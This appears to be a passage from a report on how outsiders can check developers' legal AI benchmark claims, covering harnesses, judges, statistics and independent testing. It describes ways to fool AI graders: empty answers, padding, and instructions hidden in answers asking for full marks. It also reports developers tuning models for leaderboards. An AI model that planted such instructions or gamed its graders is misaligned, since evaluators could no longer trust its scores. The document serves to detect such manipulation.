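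APEX Agents is also less independent of Harvey than it looks. Mercor says it developed the test with Harvey, and Harvey says Mercor helped build the expert data used to train Tenet, so the two companies may share ideas about what a good memo contains. *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, also published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and model answers, but Harvey says Tenet was not trained on the test.

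Redline Bench is better evidence because Crosby wrote the tasks and Harvey used Crosby's harness and judging setup. A model that had only learned to score well with Kimi 2.6 as the judge would be unlikely to improve there. Tenet's gain on APEX Agents, where Gemini 3 Flash is the judge, also makes that explanation less likely for Tenet. That explanation remains more plausible for GLM-5.1. Different judges can still share a bias.

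PRBench also uses expert rubrics, so a general trick for scoring well with rubric judges should have raised Tenet's score there. The score barely changed, which is evidence against such a trick, but it also means Tenet did not become noticeably better at answering hard legal questions. Tenet seems to have improved at working with files and producing documents, which LAB, APEX Agents and Redline Bench all require. Harvey likewise says that it improved agentic capabilities without affecting the model's understanding of textbook legal concepts.

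Finding the right clause in a stack of contracts and reporting it accurately is a large part of a junior lawyer's job, so the improvement is probably useful. It is harder to say how much of the 9 points it accounts for, because some of the habits that LAB rewards may raise scores more than they help clients. Lawyers could compare memos by Tenet and K3 without knowing which was which. This would be worth doing because *JudgmentBench* found that lawyers noticed differences between answers that Harvey's earlier rubrics had mostly missed.

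The same question applies to other companies' LAB scores, because those companies can also train on the public tasks. Moonshot AI's site for its Kimi models, Kimi (2026), reports that K3 completed 26.7% of LAB's held-out tasks in a run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 0% for Kimi K2.6. K3 may simply be a much better model, but training on similar tasks could have produced some of the increase.

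### What changes when someone else runs the benchmark

That 26.7% for untrained K3 is higher than the roughly 20% that Harvey's figures imply for Tenet, but this doesn't mean that training made the model worse. The same model can get very different scores because each tester uses its own harness and judge. K3 seems to have scored only about 11% in the Vals AI run that Harvey used as its baseline, and Mercor lists it at 14.9%.

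Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) lists the changes the firm made for its first version. The firm used its own harness and shorter prompts, and replaced Harvey's document-writing scripts with a plain tool for running code. When a conversation grew too long, the harness summarised the earlier part instead of ending the run. The firm was also stricter about file names, so an agent that saved good work under the wrong name got no credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. These changes push scores in different directions, and the published results don't show how much each one mattered.

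Scores also depend on what the judges receive. Vals AI found that its judges needed Word's tracked changes to identify which text an agent had inserted or deleted, but the program that prepared their files didn't preserve those changes. An agent could therefore edit a contract correctly and still fail the criteria. Vals AI fixed the fault and shared the fix with Harvey. Harvey has since made Word comments available to the judges too, so advice in a document's margin can now count.

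Improving the harness can raise a score as much as improving the model. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) analysed 12,510 agent runs on LAB. They added legal checklists, reference material and automatic checks to existing agents without retraining the models. This raised the criterion pass rate by 7 to 14 points, depending on the model. The weakest model completed 42 matters instead of 14, and the next weakest completed 137 instead of 47.

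Geng and Liu also found that five kinds of error, including missing facts, wrong numbers or dates and badly formed documents, accounted for about two-thirds of all failures. That is consistent with what GLM-5.1 learned in training. But Geng and Liu's system improves by studying its own failures on LAB tasks. They hide the rubrics and case facts from the part of the system that learns, yet the checklists could still come to suit LAB in particular, since a developer can fit a system to a benchmark without changing the model.

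Fireworks AI, which later helped to train Tenet, compared the two approaches more directly. It trained Kimi K2.6 on recorded attempts at LAB tasks, and the model fully completed 15 of 100 tasks. GLM 5.1 fully completed 18 without extra training, in a harness that let it get advice from Claude Opus 4.7.

The current leaderboards also differ in what counts as success. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three judges and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, an invented or wrong statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added this rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which answers lawyers preferred.

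The new rule has a large effect. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest criterion pass rate of the top 15 entries, at 96.0%, but it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and completes only 8.9% of tasks. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets slightly fewer criteria, at 94.4%, but ranks first, completing 20.8% of tasks, because it almost never makes material hallucinations.

The rule probably also explains much of the disagreement between the two leaderboards, which both use tasks and criteria written by Harvey. Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges and has no separate hallucination check. On its leaderboard, Grok 4.7 leads GPT-6 Astra by 11 points. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Grok 4.7 leads by less than 1 point and averages 0.74 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for GPT-6 Astra.

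Tenet's reward, as Harvey describes it, had no separate penalty for invented facts. Tenet does not appear on Vals AI's leaderboard or among the top 15 at Artificial Analysis, so neither ranking shows whether its gain would remain if its answers were checked for hallucinations.

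## How can an outsider check a developer's benchmark result?

It makes sense for an outsider to start with the checks that need only the developer's announcement and a calculator. Later checks need access to the grader, then paid experts, then the models, and finally new questions.

### Read the disclosure

A reader can look for six facts in an hour or so:

- who wrote the items, the answer key and the grader, and whether the same people worked on the model
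- how the author chose the items, and which models helped to filter them
- which version, settings and tools each rival had
- which model or person judged the answers, and who employs or makes the judge
- how many times each model ran, and whether the score is an average or the best run
- what the training data shares with the test, including its authors

These facts are often in notes and appendices. For example, Thomson Reuters disclosed in a note under its table that GPT-5.5 had run without its reasoning mode.

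Leaving out a few problems can change a score too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500. The result can also depend on how the tester connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one agent test between its own programming interface and the standard one.

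It also helps to read some of the benchmark's items. A lawyer who reads 20 of them can judge whether they resemble the firm's work, which can't be judged from statistics.

A fact the developer leaves out should count against a result more than a weakness it discloses, because otherwise developers have a reason to disclose less. But even with full disclosure, an outsider still has to rely on the developer's word about its training data and how many versions of the test it tried.

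### Compute the uncertainty

Suppose a model answers all 200 questions correctly, as DescrybeLM did on its practice bar exam. If its true error rate is e, it has a (1 − e)²⁰⁰ chance of a perfect score. Setting that chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

With any higher error rate, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives almost the same error rate.

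This calculation doesn't account for contamination. It treats the 200 questions as a random sample of the questions the model might face. If the model has memorised these 200 but would get only 85% of new questions right, it will score 200 out of 200, and the formula will still give 1.5% because it uses only the number of right answers. To detect the memorisation, an outsider would need to test the model on questions it can't have seen.

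When two models answer the same questions, the outsider should compare them question by question. Suppose the developer's model gets 172 out of 200 and a rival gets 164. If exactly one model is right on only ten questions, the developer's model must have won nine of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. If exactly one is right on 60 questions, the split is 34 to 26, which would happen by chance about 37% of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer has to publish item-by-item results for anyone to tell them apart. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

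Scores on small tests can vary a lot by chance. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and its average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so the differences were not statistically significant. NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that generalised linear mixed models, a more elaborate statistical method, often measure this uncertainty more precisely.

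Adding more questions narrows the confidence interval around a score, but it doesn't remove bias. A test with 10,000 questions that all suit the developer's model will give a precise but misleading score.

### Probe the grader

If the developer publishes its grader, an outsider can test it without running any of the competing models. The outsider writes answers that deserve a known mark and checks whether the grader gives it. For the question about the five-year non-compete covenant, the probes could look like this:

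| Probe | Example | What a sound grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | A blank space, or just "Solution" | Gives no points |
| Keyword list | "not enforceable restraint long" | Gives no points |
| Reversed conclusion | A good memo, rewritten to argue that the covenant binds the employee | Removes the points for the analysis and the result |
| Correct paraphrase | The same memo in different words | Gives the same score |
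| Padded text | The same memo with two pages of general background | Gives no extra points |

Nagl recommends deciding in advance how much the score may change on each probe. The outsider should also include a good answer that must score high, since a grader that fails every answer would pass several of these probes.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave model judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten responses without content, such as a colon or "Thought process:". On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B marked these responses correct 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

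Those judges are old now, but the problem persists. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports that its main judge gave points to some empty outputs in pilot runs. It now sends suspicious scores to a second judge from a different model family.

String graders can also give credit to a reply that doesn't answer the question. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the grader of MMAD, a test of whether models can spot defects in industrial products. When a model replied "The object is a nail" to a yes-or-no question, the grader chose the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked the reply correct.

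Hasan and Lwowski compared this rule with one that marks unclear replies wrong, using the same stored replies from five models. Two models' scores differed by 21 and 22 points under the two rules. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores didn't change. An outsider who tests a string grader only with clear answers would therefore find nothing wrong.

A rubric needs a harder probe than a keyword list, because few judges will accept four loose words as a memo. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. If the result is a memo that no lawyer would send to a client, the rubric is missing something, even if the judge applies it perfectly.

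In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges at a time on altered answers from four benchmarks. In one test, they edited 16 records of agents' work so that each broke the rubric. Three judges each gave the right verdict on 14 records, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. With only 16 records, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Paraphrasing caused the most trouble on student essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. But its scores across the essay tests were off by an average of 0.34 points, so most of its errors were probably small. Changes in spacing and indentation often affected the judges more than paraphrasing did.

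In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers and measured each judge's bias towards the padded version. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

If the judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, the outsider can also give it two copies of the same answer, which it should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) did this with 102 answers, and neither of its two main judges ever preferred one copy to the other. But a judge that called every comparison a tie would also pass. Under strict instructions, one of the two judges picked the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time.

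Blank answers need a separate test. A smaller judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly scored all 40 pairs of identical text as ties but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers.

An outsider can also test whether instructions hidden in an answer, such as a request for full marks, change the grade. The evidence is mixed. Nagl cites a study in which such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders, while *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found error rates below 10%. However, the judge in the latter study marked many irrelevant answers "partially correct".

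A few probes can reveal a bad grader, but passing them doesn't prove that a grader is good. If a judge correctly marks down 20 out of 20 reversed memos, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% by the formula for perfect scores. Probes also don't measure how often real answers contain the fault. A judge that accepts keyword lists, for example, will do little harm if none of the models writes them.

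### Have experts regrade a sample blind

Experts can show how the grader performs on real answers by grading the same answers themselves. They should not see the models' names or the grades it gave because, as Nagl notes, people who regrade an answer tend to agree with the first grade if they know it.

Suppose an expert marks 100 answers as pass or fail and agrees with the grader on 90. The 95% Wilson interval for the true agreement rate is about 83% to 94%. A smaller sample gives a much wider interval. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, the grader agreed with the researchers on 23 of 24 answers, but the interval ran from 79% to 99.9%.

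These intervals assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. In another part of the same study, however, an annotator checked 108 answers but only 23 distinct texts. Similarly, 100 criteria from five legal memos are weaker evidence than 100 criteria from 100 memos, because one misreading can affect many criteria in the same memo.

A grader can agree with experts at a high rate and still be useless. If the experts pass 90 of 100 answers, a grader that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. The outsider should therefore count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

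In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), three legal experts checked whether a model judge had correctly flagged answers with wrong or invented citations. They agreed with the judge on 91% of the answers, and it never flagged an answer whose citations were sound. The judge must therefore have missed bad citations in all the answers they disagreed on, so its count of citation errors is probably too low.

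The outsider should also count the grader's errors separately for each model. Suppose the 100 answers include 50 from the developer's model and 50 from a rival, and the grader wrongly passes ten, so its overall agreement with the outsider is 90%. If five of the errors belong to each model, both scores are ten points too high, but the gap between them is correct. If all ten belong to the developer's model, its score is 20 points too high and the rival's is correct.

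At least two experts should grade part of the sample, because a single expert can be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that its automatic grader agreed with a person on 38 of 40 answers, but that person was one of the benchmark's authors. With only one rater, the study could not measure how much people would disagree.

Experts who use the developer's rubric can check only whether the judge applied it correctly. To test the rubric itself, other experts have to grade the same answers without it. For example, they could notice that a memo about unpaid wages gives the right advice even though it scored three out of ten on the rubric.

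### Change the judge, the harness and the weights

The next check is whether the developer's model keeps its place when someone else makes the choices that the developer made.

Changing the judge is the simplest check. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges on four sets of answers with known human verdicts or labels. No judge was best on all four sets, and newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. If two judges rank the models differently, the outsider can't assume the newer judge is right and has to consult the experts' marks.

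Asking the same judge several times adds little. In the same study, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because it repeated its mistakes. Judges from different companies are better, although mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. The outsider should record the exact version of each judge, since Nagl cites model updates that changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

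Changing the harness costs more, because every model has to do the tasks again. The right setup depends on what the outsider wants to find out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises grading every model the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure the best each model can do. An outsider with enough money can run the benchmark both with a common harness and with each model's preferred harness. The results can differ a lot, as Kimi K3's scores on Harvey's benchmark did.

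A low score in a rerun doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open-weight models returned empty or cut-off answers, or refused requests when traffic was heavy. If the harness counts these as wrong answers, the model looks worse than it is, so the outsider should read the failed outputs before accusing the developer.

If the developer publishes a score for each part of the test, an outsider can easily recalculate the total with different weights and find how far the weights have to move before the ranking changes. Isaacus's lead over Voyage, for example, disappears when contracts count for 45% of the total instead of 30%. A model that wins every part stays first under any set of weights.

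An outsider who tries every combination of three judges, two harnesses and three sets of weights gets 18 rankings. If the developer's model comes first in all 18, its lead doesn't depend on any of those choices. But any bias in the developer's items affects all 18 rankings.

### Estimate the author's advantage

To look for bias in the items, the outsider can compare the developer's test with independent ones. Suppose the scores are as follows:

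| | Developer's own test | Independent tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 88 | 74 | +14 |
| Rivals' average | 80 | 76 | +4 |

The rivals also do better on the developer's test, which suggests that it is about four points easier. Subtracting this from the developer's gain leaves the excess, called a *difference of differences*:

(88 − 74) − (80 − 76) = 10 points

Simpler comparisons, such as the own-item test in *SemVerBench*, can't separate favouritism from difficulty. *BenchBench* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own results, where Claude and Qwen3 models did worse on questions from their own families. Subtracting the difference in rivals' scores removes the effect of difficulty, as long as the harder questions are equally hard for every model.

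The estimate is often imprecise because it combines the errors of four scores. If each score came from a separate set of 200 questions and the rivals' average was as uncertain as one model's score, the margin of error would be about 11 points. An excess of ten points could then be due to chance. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 1,000 questions per score, or usually fewer if all the models answered the same questions.

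Even a real ten-point excess on the developer's test may come from specialisation. The test might cover only contracts, where the developer's model really is better, while the independent tests also cover case law.

Outside lawyers can test whether specialisation is the cause by writing new items from the developer's description of the skill. In the example, the developer's model leads its rivals by eight points on the developer's test and trails them by two on the independent tests. If it also leads by eight on the new items, specialisation explains the whole ten-point difference. If it trails by two, the likely cause is the way the developer wrote its test. A lead of five would suggest that specialisation accounts for seven points and author's advantage for three. The lawyers may still interpret the description differently from the developer, so it would be better to have two groups write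 items separately.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used a similar method for a test of secure programming. It built one version with GPT-5 and several other models, and another with Gemini 3 Pro and a different group. It used models that had helped with neither version to work out how scores on one should correspond to scores on the other. Models that had helped build a version showed no significant advantage on it.

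The two versions also ranked the models similarly, with correlations of .93 and .91. That is weaker evidence, because a rank correlation can be high even when one model benefits greatly. If one of ten models rose three places and three others each fell one, the correlation would still be about .93.

### When the items are private

Keeping items private reduces contamination in rivals' models but prevents outsiders from reading the test. Outsiders can still compute the score's uncertainty from the number of items and the number of correct answers. If the developer publishes its grader's instructions and a few sample tasks, they can also test the grader.

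Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to check confidential test items. The developer could let outside lawyers inspect a sample, provided that the lawyers choose the items at random. If they check 30 items and find no wrong answer keys, up to 9.5% of all the items could still have one, at 95% confidence. To prove that the inspected items are the ones it used, the developer could publish a *hash* of each item before running any model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

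If a benchmark has both public and private items, an outsider can compare scores on the two parts. Suppose a model scores 90 on the public items and 78 on the private ones, while its rivals average 80 and 76. The model's drop is eight points larger than its rivals', which suggests that its developer may have trained it on the public items. This check doesn't work on the company that wrote the benchmark, because it has had access to both parts.

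The strongest protection is to use questions the developer has never seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported in August that the US standards agency would test models on hidden data in a closed environment. The programme is starting with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help outsiders check a legal benchmark.

### Validity checklists

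Published checklists can help an outsider decide what to ask. The checklist by Bean and colleagues has eight parts:

1. Define the ability precisely, including what the test leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, and check whether format rules or answer extraction affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items back.
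6. Report the sample size and uncertainty, show that the test has enough items to detect real differences, and describe any human raters and limit demographic bias in recruiting and instructing them.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from something other than the ability.
8. Justify the link between the test and real use.

Bean and colleagues wrote their checklist, which also has an interactive version, for benchmark authors. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item the author skipped. An outsider can go through the same checklist and mark which items the developer has answered with evidence.

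Other lists cover particular parts of the work. NIST's draft guidance deals with choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Yang, Hou and Yang list what a report on a model judge should contain, including how often the program failed to read the judge's verdict and what it did in those cases. They had not recorded how often this happened in one of their own experiments, where an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A.

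The eight-part checklist doesn't cover whether the benchmark's author sells a model that the test scores, or whether rival models had the same tools and settings. Both questions are important for developer-written benchmarks, so an outsider has to add them.

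## Who else could write and run the tests?

Universities, testing companies, data vendors, professional bodies, public agencies and groups of rival companies could each take over some of the work from developers. None is free of conflicts of interest, because somebody has to pay for the test, and the companies whose models are being compared often have the most money.

### What each group brings

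| Who runs the test | Who usually pays | Who sees the questions | Who decides whether to publish | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Grant-makers | Usually everyone, once the paper is out | The researchers | Measurement |
| Commercial evaluator | Its customers, who may include the companies it tests | The evaluator and whoever wrote the questions | The evaluator, unless it gives companies a veto | Running many models |
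| Data vendor | Developers who buy its training data | The vendor and its paid experts | The vendor | Recruiting specialists |
| Professional body | Its members | The body and the lawyers who help it | The body | Legal practice |
| Public agency | Taxpayers | The agency | The agency | Measurement, if it has the staff |
| Consortium of rivals | Its members | Whoever the members agree on | Whoever the members agree on | A mixture |

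In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined who could test legal AI and found that each group lacked the money, the skills or the right incentives.

Universities are good at fair comparisons. Google had announced that Gemini beat GPT-4 on MMLU, but when Stanford researchers ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 came out ahead. Legal products are harder for academics to test, because companies mostly sell them to law firms and other institutions. Academics also usually have to publish their questions, which later models can train on, and they get little credit for running an old test on new models.

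One academic study tested a Thomson Reuters research tool and found that it hallucinated on 33% of the questions. The company replied that its own tests showed a 10% error rate. Unlike the academics, the company hadn't disclosed how it built its test, so outsiders couldn't tell whether easier questions explained the gap.

University researchers can have commercial ties too. Guha and colleagues disclose that one of them advises language model companies and is a partner at AIX Ventures. Guha has consulted for Snorkel AI and Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters now owns.

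Law firms know which tasks matter in practice, but a firm that finds a better tool has a reason to hide the result from its competitors. Several firms could share the cost of a test, but the largest would probably favour the work they do most, such as big transactions, over the needs of public-interest groups and lawyers who practise alone.

Bar associations and public agencies have a duty to the public, but they often lack technical staff. Eviction rules also vary between US states and even counties, so a complete test of eviction advice might need a separate answer key for each county, updated every year. If money is short, Guha and colleagues would spend it on small tests of tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, since those people are the least able to check the advice.

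### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how much control a developer can keep when an outside group writes and runs the test. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth version thanked OpenAI for its support and appeared on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promoted o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, as the AI news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

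Epoch AI published the terms only in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

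More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that many of them had known little about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the lack of openness was a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but Epoch AI had told only some of them.

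Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics on the forum pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by testing many small experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever design changes raised the score. A rival would get a score only when Epoch AI ran the test. One contributor added that even a written promise would be hard to check. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

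Without a sponsor, the benchmark might have been much smaller. A commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before making the agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), now discloses this access. It also reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Outside authorship had not prevented errors in 42% of the problems, and the restriction on sharing questions limited who could look for mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark at its release, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so OpenAI's access didn't guarantee its models first place, though it may have raised their scores.

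Epoch AI built a later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from unsolved problems, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences. *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board selects them and a computer checks the solutions. No sponsor can get early access to the answers, because nobody has them. This works well in mathematics, but it wouldn't work for legal memos, because no program can check whether a memo is sound.

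### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the public writes the questions and chooses the better answers, but developers have found ways to influence the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private model variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon in early 2025. According to The Decoder, they estimated that a company could gain about 100 points by entering ten nearly identical models and publishing only the best.

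The study also found that the Arena showed some companies' models to users far more often than others', which let those companies collect more of the users' questions and votes. When the researchers trained a model on more Arena data, it did better on the Arena but slightly worse on outside tests. The Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 models without explanation, and open-weight models were especially likely to be dropped.

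LMArena, which runs the site, rejected these conclusions. It said that private testing helps companies learn what users like, that every developer may submit models, and that only the released model enters the ranking. It also objected that the researchers' simulation treated all the variants as equally good, when real variants differ in quality.

The objection about the simulation is partly right. If one variant really is better, a company that releases it has improved its product. But the winner's score usually includes some luck, so it will be too high unless the ranking uses only votes cast after the company made its choice. LMArena's claim about released models is harder to accept. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for the Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse.

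The researchers also had a conflict of interest, since Cohere led the study and competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI. The study recommends limiting private variants, permanently publishing their scores and distributing user votes more fairly, all of which could help a smaller company such as Cohere. Cohere's interest is a good reason to check the analysis, but it doesn't change how many variants Meta tested. LMArena publishes its code and millions of user interactions, so other researchers can check some of the claims.

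### When the tester sells training data

Data vendors employ the experts that a difficult benchmark needs, but they also sell those experts' work to the developers whose models they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and has had OpenAI and Cohere as customers. A vendor that ranks a large customer last may lose that customer's business.

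The vendor can also favour its customers' models by accident if the experts who wrote a model's training examples later judge its answers. Bansal and Maini simulated this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two vendors' experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' answers to about 800 new questions.

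The winner depended on the judge. When GPT-4o judged, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the time, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. When Claude judged, that model's share of wins fell by 11.6 points, and the model trained on Claude's answers won 60.9% of the time.

Hundreds of human experts would probably have more varied tastes than a single language model, so the bias at a real vendor may be smaller. A shared style guide could make their tastes more alike. The same concern applies to Mercor in law, since it helped build both Tenet's training data and the APEX Agents test.

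Bansal and Maini propose that vendors disclose their financial ties to the companies they rank and put a barrier between their sales and testing divisions, as financial firms do. Disclosure would help readers judge the risk of favouritism, but it wouldn't change the experts' preferences. To address those, the vendor would need one group of people to write the training data and another to judge the models.

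### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's *content* and publishing its *design*. The content is the questions, the answer key, the scoring rule and the way item scores combine into a total. The design is the ability the test should measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

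Their example is the SAT, a US university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore examine the test's purpose and the evidence for its validity without seeing upcoming questions.

Tests are harder to keep secret when the test-taker is a language model. A student may remember a few questions, but a company that hosts its own model receives the full text of every question. If it keeps those questions, they may end up in its training data. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the questions regularly. This would be expensive in law, since replacing all of *Legal Research Bench* would take attorneys roughly 1,650 hours, at about four hours per question.

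Supporters of full openness object that outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, and would rather keep adding new public questions. Others would hide the design as well, because they think any disclosure helps developers game the test. Truong and colleagues' plan hides how much each part counts, which may encourage developers to improve on every part. But it also prevents buyers, such as a law firm that mostly handles contracts, from recalculating the total for their own work. The host could avoid this problem by publishing a separate score for each part.

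The plan also works only if somebody other than a developer holds the questions.

### An exam that a community runs

Wohnig and colleagues propose a shared examination system called PeerBench and have built a prototype. Many contributors would write the tests, so nobody would need to trust a single author.

A contributor submits a private test with a program that scores the answers, and a central server records a hash of both. All registered models then take the test. At least three reviewers see small random samples of it and rate its quality from –1 to 2. When the test is retired, the server publishes everything, including the models' answers. In the full plan, contributors and reviewers pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

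Better tests count more towards a model's score:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation

The reputation term is the contributor's reputation points divided by 100, capped at 2. The weight can't fall below zero. For a test of quality 1, the weight is 0.7 if the contributor has no reputation points and 1.3 if they have 200. An established contributor's test can therefore count almost twice as much as a newcomer's test of the same quality. This discourages spam, but it also gives a small group of early contributors a lot of influence.

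Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus, which could cause problems in law. A lawyer who alone noticed that an answer key had overlooked the unpaid wages in the covenant case would lose reputation despite being right.

Testing each model as soon as it comes out also carries a risk, because a company may have kept questions from an earlier model's test and used them to train its next one. Testing every model on the same day prevents this, but companies then have to wait, and scores from different dates are harder to compare. Wohnig and colleagues would offer both options. They suggest a neutral body such as NIST could host the system, with submission fees and public money covering the cost.

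### The Vals Legal AI Report

Eight law firms and Vals AI tried a version of outside testing for the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025. The firms chose the tasks and supplied more than 500 questions with reference answers and marking criteria. Vals AI used a language model to grade the responses, because marking them by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. It also hired ordinary lawyers through another company to answer the same questions, without telling them they were in a study.

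The companies that made the tools didn't write the questions or grade the answers, but they had considerable control over which results the public saw. Each company chose which tasks its product would attempt, and could withdraw from any task or the whole study before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report. Harvey withdrew from a task on searching US company filings, and vLex from one on building chronologies.

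Five of the 25 combinations of product and task that companies had entered are therefore missing from the results. Harvey's product had the best score of any AI tool on five of its six remaining tasks. On the task from which Harvey withdrew, the only tool left was Vecflow's Oliver, which scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%.

Vals AI at least identified the withdrawals, so readers know which results are missing. It considered the companies' approval essential to the study, and some might have refused to take part without the right to withdraw. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer, but did not say which.

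### Dividing the work

Developers know how their systems work and where they fail, so excluding them altogether would waste that knowledge. They can suggest tasks, describe common failures and help set up their own products. Others can then choose the questions, grade the answers and publish the results.

NIST has tested face recognition in roughly this way since 1994. Companies submit their systems, and NIST runs them on images the companies haven't seen, then publishes the results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. Face recognition is easier to score than legal work, however, because NIST can know whether two photographs show the same person.

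Guha and colleagues recommend a consortium when an organisation can afford to coordinate a legal benchmark but not to run one alone. Public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, and academics would set the rules for building and running the test. Law firms would provide money, as well as lawyers to write the questions and assess the answers, and developers would give technical help. Bar associations could give the lawyers credit towards their compulsory training.

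The model for such a consortium is MLPerf, which universities and large technology companies set up in 2018 to measure how well computer hardware runs machine learning. A legal consortium would have more to argue about, since its members would first have to agree on what counts as good legal work. Law firms might also demand a period of private access to the results, so that competitors who paid nothing couldn't use them immediately.

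Public or charitable funding would reduce the need for such bargains. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend long-term funding for AI testing outside the leading developers. They list their employer, the research organisation RAND, among the bodies that already do some of this work, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation.

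Existing legal tests have each given outsiders part of the work. The Vals report let law firms control the questions but allowed vendors to withhold results. Outside companies grade models on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and publish the scores, but Harvey writes the tasks and rubrics. A future test could have law firms choose the questions and an outside evaluator publish every result. Each vendor would have to agree to publication before testing began. Some would probably refuse, but law firms could persuade them more easily than researchers could, because firms can decline to buy a product whose maker won't take part.
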